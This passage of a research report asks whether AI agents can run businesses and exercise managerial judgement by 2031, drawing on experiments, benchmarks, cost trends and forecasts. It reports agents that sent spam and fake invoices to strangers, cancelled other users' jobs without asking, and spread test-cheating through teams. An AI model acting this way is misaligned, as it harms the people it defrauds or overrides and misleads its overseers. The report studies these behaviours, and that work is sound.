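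### What three days can show

Very few new businesses make a profit in their first three days, whoever runs them. Their websites have no reviews, returning customers or place in search results, so they have to pay for nearly every visitor. All 12 sales in MMM-Bench came through Google ads. The launch fell in the Christmas season, which helps a business that sells Santa visits and may hurt one that sells to builders. With only five businesses per model, one bad idea can change the models' ranking. Without the funeral programmes, Fable 5.2's average loss would have been about $128.

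No human founders ran businesses under the same conditions, so the losses alone cannot show whether the models did worse than people would have. The one human figure Faisal gives is that businesses run by people typically sell to 4% of those who click on their advertisements. Fable 5.2 sold to about 1.7%. At 4%, with the same spending and the same average sale, its revenue would have been about $1,642 and its average loss about $14 instead of $203. The actual loss would be slightly larger, because extra orders usually cost something to deliver and the published losses leave out the cost of running the models. The calculation also suggests that a competent human might only have broken even. Even 4% may be too much to expect of a three-day-old business, because the typical figure probably includes many established sites with loyal customers.

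The ban on contacting strangers removed another ordinary way to find customers. Two experiments by another company, Bottleneck Labs, had no such ban. In the first, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, GPT-5.6 Sol took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours with $350 and unlimited use of the model. It made several sound improvements to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

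The second experiment had seven models, each with $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had no revenue either, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it then sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it had not done. Another, Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its time, in one case for more than 40 hours in a row. (Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately.)

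More freedom to market therefore did not produce sales in this experiment, and it caused far more harm. But the ban may still have held MMM-Bench's models back. Many small firms would find their first clients by politely calling twenty local builders, and none of these experiments tested whether an agent could do that well. Bottleneck Labs also published the cost of running its models, which MMM-Bench left out. The seven models cost about $2,800 to run, nearly eight times the $360 they spent on everything else.

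Longer experiments would give stronger evidence, but the shop and the café still lack customers after more than seven months, so their problem is not just a slow start. In all these businesses, agents were much better at building things than at finding people who would pay for them. Developers can train agents to code by rewarding work that passes automatic checks, but no program can check whether the residents of a particular street want to buy candles.

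### A simulated year

Simulations let researchers run the same business many times, which removes much of the luck. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand expensive refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

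GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best agents found good prices and kept working at the same rate all year, an improvement on earlier systems, which failed on long tasks. In the original version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account, according to technews.

How these balances compare with human performance depends on the human standard used. An AI model first beat Andon Labs' human baseline on the original benchmark in May 2025. But for the second version, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. Astra's balance is about a quarter of that, though no person is known to have earned $63,000 in the simulation.

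The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, an agent would reach $63,000 in about 58 months, in the summer of 2031. This date is rough because Astra's lead over the previous best model equalled more than five months of progress, and progress may not stay linear for five years. Even then, the agent would have mastered a business whose product, location and goal someone else had chosen.

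Simulating a larger company is harder because it requires simulated colleagues. According to *CoworkerBench* (2026), the simulated people in a benchmark called ORGWorld follow prewritten scripts. Scripts make it easier to compare agents, but a scripted colleague can respond sensibly only to actions the scriptwriter foresaw, and these may not include the unusual ones a good manager would try.

*CoworkerBench* includes a financial analyst's day in which the agent must send the finance chief a board presentation by 4 p.m. At 9:45, somebody presses it for an early answer. An agent that replies "Most likely yes" fails one of the task's nine checks, because it should have withheld an answer. Claudius would have benefited from training on cases like this.

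Researchers had compared AI with chief executives in a simulation by 2024, when Hamza Mudassir and colleagues described in the *Harvard Business Review* how OpenAI's GPT-4o had run a simulated car company. It did better on most measures than human players, who included bank executives. But it coped badly with sudden shocks to the market, and the simulated board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best student players. The vending simulation might not reveal this weakness if its difficulties, however realistic, are of kinds that models can learn to expect.

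### Good advice and an untested plan

An AI could also advise owners and leave the decisions to them. Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom could ask an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for help over WhatsApp. The adviser had no detectable effect on the businesses' average performance, because owners whose businesses were already doing well gained from the advice while those who were struggling did worse with it. The struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems, which may explain some of the difference. Successful owners may also have been better at recognising which suggestions to ignore.

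The model in that trial is now several generations old, and current models can produce far better plans. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter, Prebid Brief, that would tell equipment sellers about local governments' planned park and water projects before bidding opened. To write the first issues, the model read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. It also produced a marketing plan and suggested prices.

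Mollick would have been impressed to receive this from a team of business students at the end of a semester. The model estimated its own chance of success at 20–40%. That estimate suggests some realism, since founders are often overconfident, but one forecast can't show whether the model's probabilities are accurate.

The model had begun to schedule its own tasks and asked permission to send records requests to governments, but Mollick told it to make only a demonstration, so nobody found out whether the plan would work. Much of the infrastructure the plan assumed did not exist yet, and the worry was that customers would get something poor for their money. Mollick thought a person could make a real attempt at it by working a few hours a week.

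Most of those hours would probably go on selling. At $50 a month, the newsletter would need 34 subscribers for a full year to bring in $20,000. In MMM-Bench, 1.7% of the people who clicked on advertisements for Fable 5.2's businesses subscribed. If the newsletter relied on advertisements and matched that rate, it would have to pay for 2,000 clicks by people who sell playground equipment and water pumps, and then keep every subscriber for the whole year.

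## Low cost and large scale: prices, access, and many agents at once

Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 running seven models for 72 hours, and the models earned nothing. If the cost of such work fell as fast as the cost of answering exam questions has, repeating the experiment a year later would cost about $215. The expectation that AI will match senior professionals' judgement cheaply and at scale by about 2031 depends on costs falling like this, on ordinary companies having access to the best systems, and on large numbers of agents working together without their mistakes accumulating.

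### Two price trends

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

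Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other studies with yearly falls ranging from about 3-fold on one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. The 13-fold figure is therefore a rough average and could be far off for any particular kind of work.

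The newest models can cost more than the ones they replace, but the price per token is a poor guide to the price of a finished job. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. On a broad set of tests, Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol for the same overall score. On coding, it scored slightly higher and cost about the same per task, because it used only a third as many tokens.

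These trends are compatible because one follows a fixed standard and the other follows the best model available. A company pays less each year if it is happy with last year's standard, but may not if it always needs the best model. If no model meets the standard of a senior professional yet, the price of meeting it has not begun to fall. Suppose a model first meets it at the end of 2030, at $1,000 per decision. By the end of 2031, a 13-fold fall would reduce the price to $77, and a 75-fold fall would reduce it to $13. If the first such model arrived in November 2031, its decisions would still cost about $1,000 at the five-year mark.

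### What the trend would do to a $150 project

The Remote Labor Index gives a better idea of what long tasks cost. The Center for AI Safety let most of its newer agents spend up to $50 on each freelance project, and let Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, spend up to $150. The freelancers' median price was $200, according to Scale, but a few expensive projects raised the average to $600.

Fable 5's apparent cost advantage over a person doesn't account for rejected work. Clients would have accepted only 15.8% of its projects, so each acceptable one would have cost about $950 if every project had used the full $150. The actual cost was probably lower, because the Center set the $150 limit high enough that most projects would finish below it.

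The table shows how the $150 would fall at three rates. The first is Roodman and Bye's average, the second is their rate for performance levels that models reached two years earlier, and the third is a cautious assumption.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $11.54 | $0.89 | $0.0004 |
| 4.7-fold | $31.91 | $6.79 | $0.07 |
| 2-fold | $75.00 | $37.50 | $4.69 |

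Even if prices fell at the slowest rate, running the model would cost less than $5 per project by 2031. But if its performance stayed the same, clients would still reject five out of six projects.

The 13-fold rate may also not apply to long projects. The benchmarks behind it have definite answers, while a freelance project may require an agent to operate design software, inspect screenshots and revise its work many times. Some of the cost of such a project is for the computers the agents work on rather than for tokens, and the price of computing has fallen much more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

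Companies may also spend the savings on better work. The Center for AI Safety found that its critic agent, which sends work back for revision, could produce better results with a larger budget. If tokens became 13 times cheaper, a company might buy 13 times as much revision and spend as much as before. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy that could be reversed, because AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money.

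### The cost of checking

A company that checks an AI's work, and has a person redo whatever fails, can expect to pay:

expected cost = model cost + review cost + (chance of rejection × cost of doing the work by hand)

If a freelance project costs the median $200 and a review costs $20, trying Fable 5 first at its $150 limit has an expected cost of $150 + $20 + 0.842 × $200, or about $338. The 0.842 is the chance that the model's work is rejected and the freelancer has to be hired anyway. Hiring the freelancer from the start would be much cheaper. A 13-fold fall in the model's cost would reduce the total to $200, the same as the freelancer's price. Nearly all further savings would then have to come from better work, because making the model free would save only another $12, while raising the acceptance rate to 80% would save $128.

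Patwardhan and colleagues used the same formula for GDPval. The average task cost $361 when a professional did it and $86 when a professional reviewed a model's attempt. These are the results for three of the models they tested in 2025, counting only outright wins as acceptable:

| Model | Win rate | Saving with no review | Saving with review and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 times cheaper | None (11% more expensive) |
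| o3 | 35.2% | 480 times cheaper | 1.13 times cheaper |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 times cheaper | 1.18 times cheaper |

Using GPT-5 cost $307, 15% less than the $361 for a professional. The model's attempt cost about 76 cents, 1/474 of the professional's cost, but review added $86 and repairs added 61% of the $361. GPT-4o was much cheaper to run than GPT-5, but professionals had to redo so much of its work that using it lost money.

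Newer models do better. At GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%, the whole process would be about two and a half times cheaper if a company accepted every piece of work that was at least as good as a professional's. But as long as human review costs $86 per task, even a free and perfect model could make the process only 4.2 times cheaper.

Patwardhan and colleagues also considered letting the model try again after each failure, which raised GPT-5's saving to 1.63 times. They assumed that every new attempt has the same chance of success as the first, which may be too optimistic because models often fail the same task repeatedly. In the APEX-Agents benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash failed all eight attempts at 63% of the tasks, and a company would have paid for eight reviews of each. However, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people learn to write better requests and review faster. Their estimate also leaves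 out the review that a professional's own work usually gets, which makes AI look relatively more expensive than it is.

A more serious omission is the cost of disasters. Graders rated a little under 2% of GPT-5's work as catastrophic. If reviewers missed one in ten of those cases, and each miss cost the company $50,000, that would add about $100 to the average task, nearly twice the $54 that GPT-5 saves. A fair comparison would subtract the cost of disasters caused by professionals, but nobody measured those.

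Review is also likely to cost more for decisions that depend heavily on judgement. On GDPval, checking a task cost about a quarter as much as doing it. A director who reviews an AI's recommendation to drop a supplier has to read the same files and judge how much the customers' trust is worth, which is most of the work of deciding. If making the decision costs $500, reviewing it costs $400 and the AI is right 90% of the time, the company saves an average of $50 per decision after redoing the wrong ones. To save much more, it has to leave most decisions unreviewed.

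### Who can get the best models

Open-weight models are the surest route to wide availability because companies can download them and run them on their own computers. Amazon released one called Ergo on December 1, 2026. Amazon (2026) tested it on software tasks from its own businesses, after keeping those tasks out of the training data. Ergo passed 65% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's.

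The size of the gap varies greatly between tests. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5, at 74% against 71%. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Ergo scored 21% and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. Amazon considers its private tasks the most objective measure of how Ergo will do on customers' problems. Ergo may still do better on those tasks than on customers' problems, because a company's own model may suit that company's work.

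A tenfold difference in cost can also shrink in practice. *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* (Bien) compares both models on the same job, turning a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost $0.21 to $0.35, and Opus 5.5 cost $1.04, three to five times as much. Opus 5.5 asked whether to leave a guest's personal topic out of the summary, while Ergo included it without asking. But Ergo opened the pages it linked to and noticed that one start-up's team was joining another company. Opus 5.5 missed this because it guessed the addresses without opening the pages. One podcast proves little about either model, but a company would want an assistant that both asks about personal material and checks its links.

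Open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed models. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best one was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, although some of the scores came from only a few tests. Ergo's performance is consistent with that lag, since it did better on Amazon's private tasks than GPT-5.5, a leading model from April. If the lag stays the same and closed models reach a given standard by early 2031, a model that meets it would be available to download by the end of that year. The lag could be longer for judgement, because open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks when Epoch AI tried to automate its own work.

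Governments can restrict access as well. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI, at the government's request, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework. A company that relied on one of the withdrawn models to set its prices would have needed a replacement for almost three weeks. Nobody can withdraw a model the company has already downloaded, which is a reason to choose a downloadable model even if it is somewhat weaker.

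### How small errors add up

Low prices make it possible to run huge numbers of agents at once. In the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) describes an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon be running. The estimate is an upper bound and assumes cheap models. At that scale, even a low error rate would produce many errors.

Suppose an agent makes each decision correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting 50 decisions in a row right is 0.98^50, or 36%. At 99% accuracy the chance is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. An agent that has to run a business for a year without anyone checking its work therefore needs to be far more reliable than one that answers single questions.

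One mistake in a series of fifty decisions doesn't always ruin the rest. A shop that orders too many napkins can order fewer next month. If a check catches nine out of ten errors before they do harm, the 98% agent has a 90% chance of making 50 decisions without a harmful error. The calculation is most worrying for errors that are hard to notice or undo, such as a wrong figure that every later decision relies on.

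*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency directly, using 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 right answers in total, they succeeded on only 86% of the groups on average. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% on a single try to 63% on the stricter test.

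If the five models' errors had been independent, they would have given 16 right answers in a row only about 60% of the time. They did better because a model tends to fail the same few questions repeatedly and answer the others reliably. This helps a company that can identify those questions, but asking the model again will not reveal them.

Most of these failures have little to do with business judgement, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The more relevant failures, about 8%, came from answering the familiar version of a question and overlooking a changed detail, or from accepting a false premise. For example, the model gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after Kelly and colleagues had changed the key condition. Experienced managers also make this mistake when a new case resembles an old one, but companies pay them in large part to notice the difference.

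People also made mistakes on the exam. Kelly and colleagues gave one question from each group to four people with only pen and paper, who answered 91% correctly. The best models beat that on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had failed and kept only those that at least three of the four people solved. They did not ask people the same questions repeatedly, so we can't tell from the exam whether people are more consistent than the models.

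### When agents work in teams

A company run by AI would need many agents, each with its own job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents on the same tasks, using the same model for both. The team had one project manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

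These aims conflict because 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis, and a budget of $1,000 per patient pays for treating only 14. The agents therefore had to decide how much money a life was worth, which is the kind of weighing that Agrawal and colleagues call judgement.

The teams put much more weight on saving money than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With Claude Opus 4.7, it was 36 points lower. Two less capable models showed differences of only 1 and 5 points, so using a more capable model did not make the team safer. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models. A company could not have predicted how its team of agents would behave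 from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task to diffused responsibility. Each programmer looked after one part of the program, and the teams were less likely to test the whole program on patient data. When an agent did notice that the program was missing sick patients, it often treated this as somebody else's problem. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on this task, but less of it on the news task. Skyfall AI's agents had a similar problem with ownership when they passed a website update back and forth.

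Srinivasan and colleagues tried having agents review one another's work, telling the reviewers to look for safety problems, and giving the team a group chat, but none of these remedies worked reliably. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the job. This is cheap, but someone has to know in advance which aim the team is likely to neglect. All five models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

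Agents can also get in one another's way when each serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, which Claude Opus 5 agents never did.

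Clear instructions also helped a great deal here. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. Teams running on Opus 5 succeeded 70.5% of the time. Many of the patients they failed could have been seen that day, but the agents avoided moving routine appointments and offered later dates. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent not to put off urgent patients, to act on what it heard from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The agents could already do the work, but they needed a person to set the priorities, as a senior manager at a clinic would.

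Cheating can also spread through a team of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could honestly submit code that failed the test or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

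Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the team's records cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Other agents can still learn from rejected work how to get past the test, so a company would do better to remove that work from the shared records. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

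Vaid's experiments created strong pressure to cheat, because no honest work could pass the test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Real work is often less extreme, though a sales target that nobody can meet honestly would create the same pressure. The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and never copied one.

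### Why copies make the same mistakes

Two copies of a model have identical parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Given the same information and instructions, both copies have the same chance of choosing a particular option. Models pick their words partly at random, so the copies can give different answers when the options are close, but they rarely do when the model strongly favours one answer.

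*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows that agents can waste resources by all making the same choice, even when each one behaves sensibly. Sixteen agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each had one job to send to either server A, which could process six jobs per round, or server B, which could process two. All 16 chose A, which turned ten away. Those ten could see that B had been idle, so they all switched to B, which turned away eight. Those eight then returned to A. The agents took four rounds to finish, but would have needed only two if they had split up. In a related experiment with two other models, agents spread out and completed more jobs when each was given a different number, even without instructions for using it.

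The same problem weakens the usual remedy for mistakes, which is to ask several advisers and go with the majority. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much the extra opinions are worth. If *N* advisers have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about as much as this number of independent advisers:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

The more correlated a group of advisers is, the fewer independent advisers it is worth, down to one if the correlation is perfect. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between forecasters running on the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Some models also barely vary their answers when a question is repeated. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted the votes of individual citizens and gave the same answer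 in all five runs for more than 99% of them, so repeating the question could not correct its errors.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In the forecasting study, the correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten of them were worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found almost the same for a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The paper suggests that the companies train on much of the same internet text, use similar methods to make models helpful, and build them in similar ways.

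A majority vote among models can even do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. Humanity's First Exam has an extreme case, a single question about positions in space that 15 of the 18 models got wrong.

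Combining models can still be worthwhile. On Metaculus, teams of the best forecasting bots did better than the top bot alone. Those bots were all strong, had different builders and searched for news in different ways, whereas in the Colombian vote weak models outvoted the best one. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore probably choose a strong model from another developer and give it different sources, or ask a person. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models tend to do badly on different kinds of question, so a person may notice something that several models missed.

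Shared errors also change the risk for a company that runs the same model everywhere. Suppose a retailer has 1,000 shops, and each manager has a 2% chance of badly misjudging how much stock to buy for Christmas. If the managers decide independently, about 20 shops get it wrong, and the other 980 can easily cover the loss. If copies of one model decide for every shop and share the same blind spot, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 shops get it wrong together, and otherwise none do. The average number of bad decisions is the same, but the second arrangement could bankrupt the company. However, once someone finds the blind spot, a single change to the instructions may correct it in every shop, while 1,000 managers would each have to learn the lesson.

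## The argument over five years: forecasts, critics and replies

All the results so far come from systems that existed by December 2026, but the expectation concerns 2031. Some forecasters think AI will close the remaining gaps within a year or two, while others expect change to take decades. They often disagree because they are forecasting different things. An AI might do most of the tasks in a job without being able to do the whole job, and a company might refuse to give an AI a job it could do.

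### The forecasts

In a February 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, made one of the boldest forecasts. He expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He predicted that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, referring to the work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. Fortune (2026) reported the interview on February 13, so the predicted date falls between February and August 2027.

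*Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that by June Suleyman was making a weaker claim, that AI would automate mundane tasks within 18 months without taking over white-collar jobs. Both claims could turn out to be true. If AI takes over 12 of a lawyer's 20 regular tasks, most of the tasks are automated, but the firm still needs the lawyer if the other eight are the difficult ones and fill 70% of the week. In December, Suleyman predicted that models would exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest, according to *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

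Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs within one to five years. The Decoder reports that he thinks AI could be better than people in many areas within one or two years, but expects the labour market to react later. Satya Nadella, Suleyman's boss at Microsoft, expects people to move on to new and more demanding tasks as AI automates their current ones.

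Anson Ho's forecasts are more cautious and much easier to check. In February 2026, after AI agents had failed at three pieces of Epoch AI's work, Ho estimated when an agent would do each of them well enough to use:

| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article, with two rounds of comments from staff | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
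| Copy an article to Epoch's website and to Substack | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho could base the website forecast on a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI completes, but there was no such trend for writing, so Ho relied on intuition. Ho expects AI to do large parts of the job between 2027 and 2029, and all of it after "a handful more years". That puts full automation of the job in the early 2030s, close to the five-year date but quite possibly after it.

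*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has a much faster timeline. In it, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence (ability far beyond the best humans) during 2027. Two of its writers checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the transition to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, they raised the figure to about 75%, which would put the transition between about August 2027 and late 2028. They expect slower growth in computing power and staff to cause some further delay, before counting any help that AI gives to AI research.

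### The record of earlier forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most groups had underestimated progress, contrary to the usual complaint that AI's supporters promise too much. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

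| What they forecast | Whose forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
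| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were more optimistic than most but still far too low. One reason is that Todd was unsure whether progress would continue at the faster rate that began in 2024 or fall back to the older one, and often chose a number halfway between the two. The faster trend continued. Todd also underestimated how much small gains matter at the bottom of a percentage scale. A model that improves from 2% to 4% has made about as much progress as one that improves from 10% to 20%, though the gain looks more like a move from 10% to 12%.

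Todd suggests reading a company leader's forecast of six months as six to 18 months. Applied to Suleyman's forecast of 12 to 18 months, this rule gives a range from February 2027 to August 2030, which is still before the end of 2031.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports much less accurate predictions. By August 2026, five of the 12 predictions it tracks had been settled, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site collects the most publicised predictions, so its 20% success rate is a poor guide to forecasts in general. It also counts a prediction that came true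 a year late as a miss, which Todd's rule would not. Even so, a company that had hired or dismissed people according to those dates would have made expensive mistakes.

Most of the outcomes that forecasters underestimated are easy to measure, such as scores, sales and proofs. Progress on work that is harder to mark has so far been closer to the cautious forecasts. Ho gave AI at most a 10% chance of doing each of the three tasks by the end of 2026, and in November Hong found that no model met the employee standard on Epoch's newer set of tasks. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or total economic output by now. Todd's results are therefore a good reason to expect rapid progress on benchmarks, but a weaker reason to expect it in business judgement.

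### Extending the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a better basis for extrapolation than a mathematics benchmark, because human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the work. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. A straight line through percentages would eventually pass 100%, so forecasters often use log-odds instead:

log-odds of *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

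The index is zero when *p* is 50%, and it changes by the same amount between 10% and 50% as between 50% and 90%. It rose from −3.66 to −1.67, or about 0.249 a month. At that rate, it would take about seven months to rise the further 1.67 needed to reach 50%, and about 16 months to rise the 3.87 needed to reach 90%.

| Assumption, counting from July 2026 | 50% of projects | 90% of projects |
|---|---|---|
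| Log-odds keep rising at the same rate | February 2027 | November 2027 |
| Half of the past rise came from better tools and more time, and does not recur | Late summer 2027 | Early 2029 |
| The score rises by a steady 1.7 percentage points a month | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |

All of these dates are before the end of 2031. The second row shows the dates if half of the rise came from the later agents' better scaffolds and longer working time, since such a large improvement in working conditions will be hard to repeat. The half is only for illustration, because nobody has measured the actual share. The starting point is also uncertain, because 2.5% was only six projects out of 240. If the first agent had completed nine, the date for 50% would be nearly two months later.

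A larger problem is that agents complete the easiest projects first. The log-odds calculation allows for some very hard projects, but it assumes that difficulty rises smoothly, with many projects just beyond what the best agent can do. Some projects may instead require a skill that no agent has, such as the Center for AI Safety's example of testing a game as it is played. If 40% of projects do, the score could rise quickly to 60% and stay there until a model acquired the missing skills.

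Scores sometimes pass quickly through the middle of the scale. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That is a rise in log-odds of about 0.35 a month, faster than the rate assumed in the first row of the table. But FrontierMath's problems have exact answers, which makes them easier to train for than designing an advertisement or a floor plan. Even a score of 90% on the index would be little evidence that AI can choose a company's strategy well, because the index's projects don't include that task.

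### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It gives the same tasks to people and to models, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the model succeeds half the time. In the standard version, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are:

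*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*k*

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 40 hours and *k* is 1, so that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The model then succeeds on 50% of 40-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks, but it is 99% reliable only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. The 99% figure matters much more than the 50% one to a company that wants to stop checking an AI's decisions.

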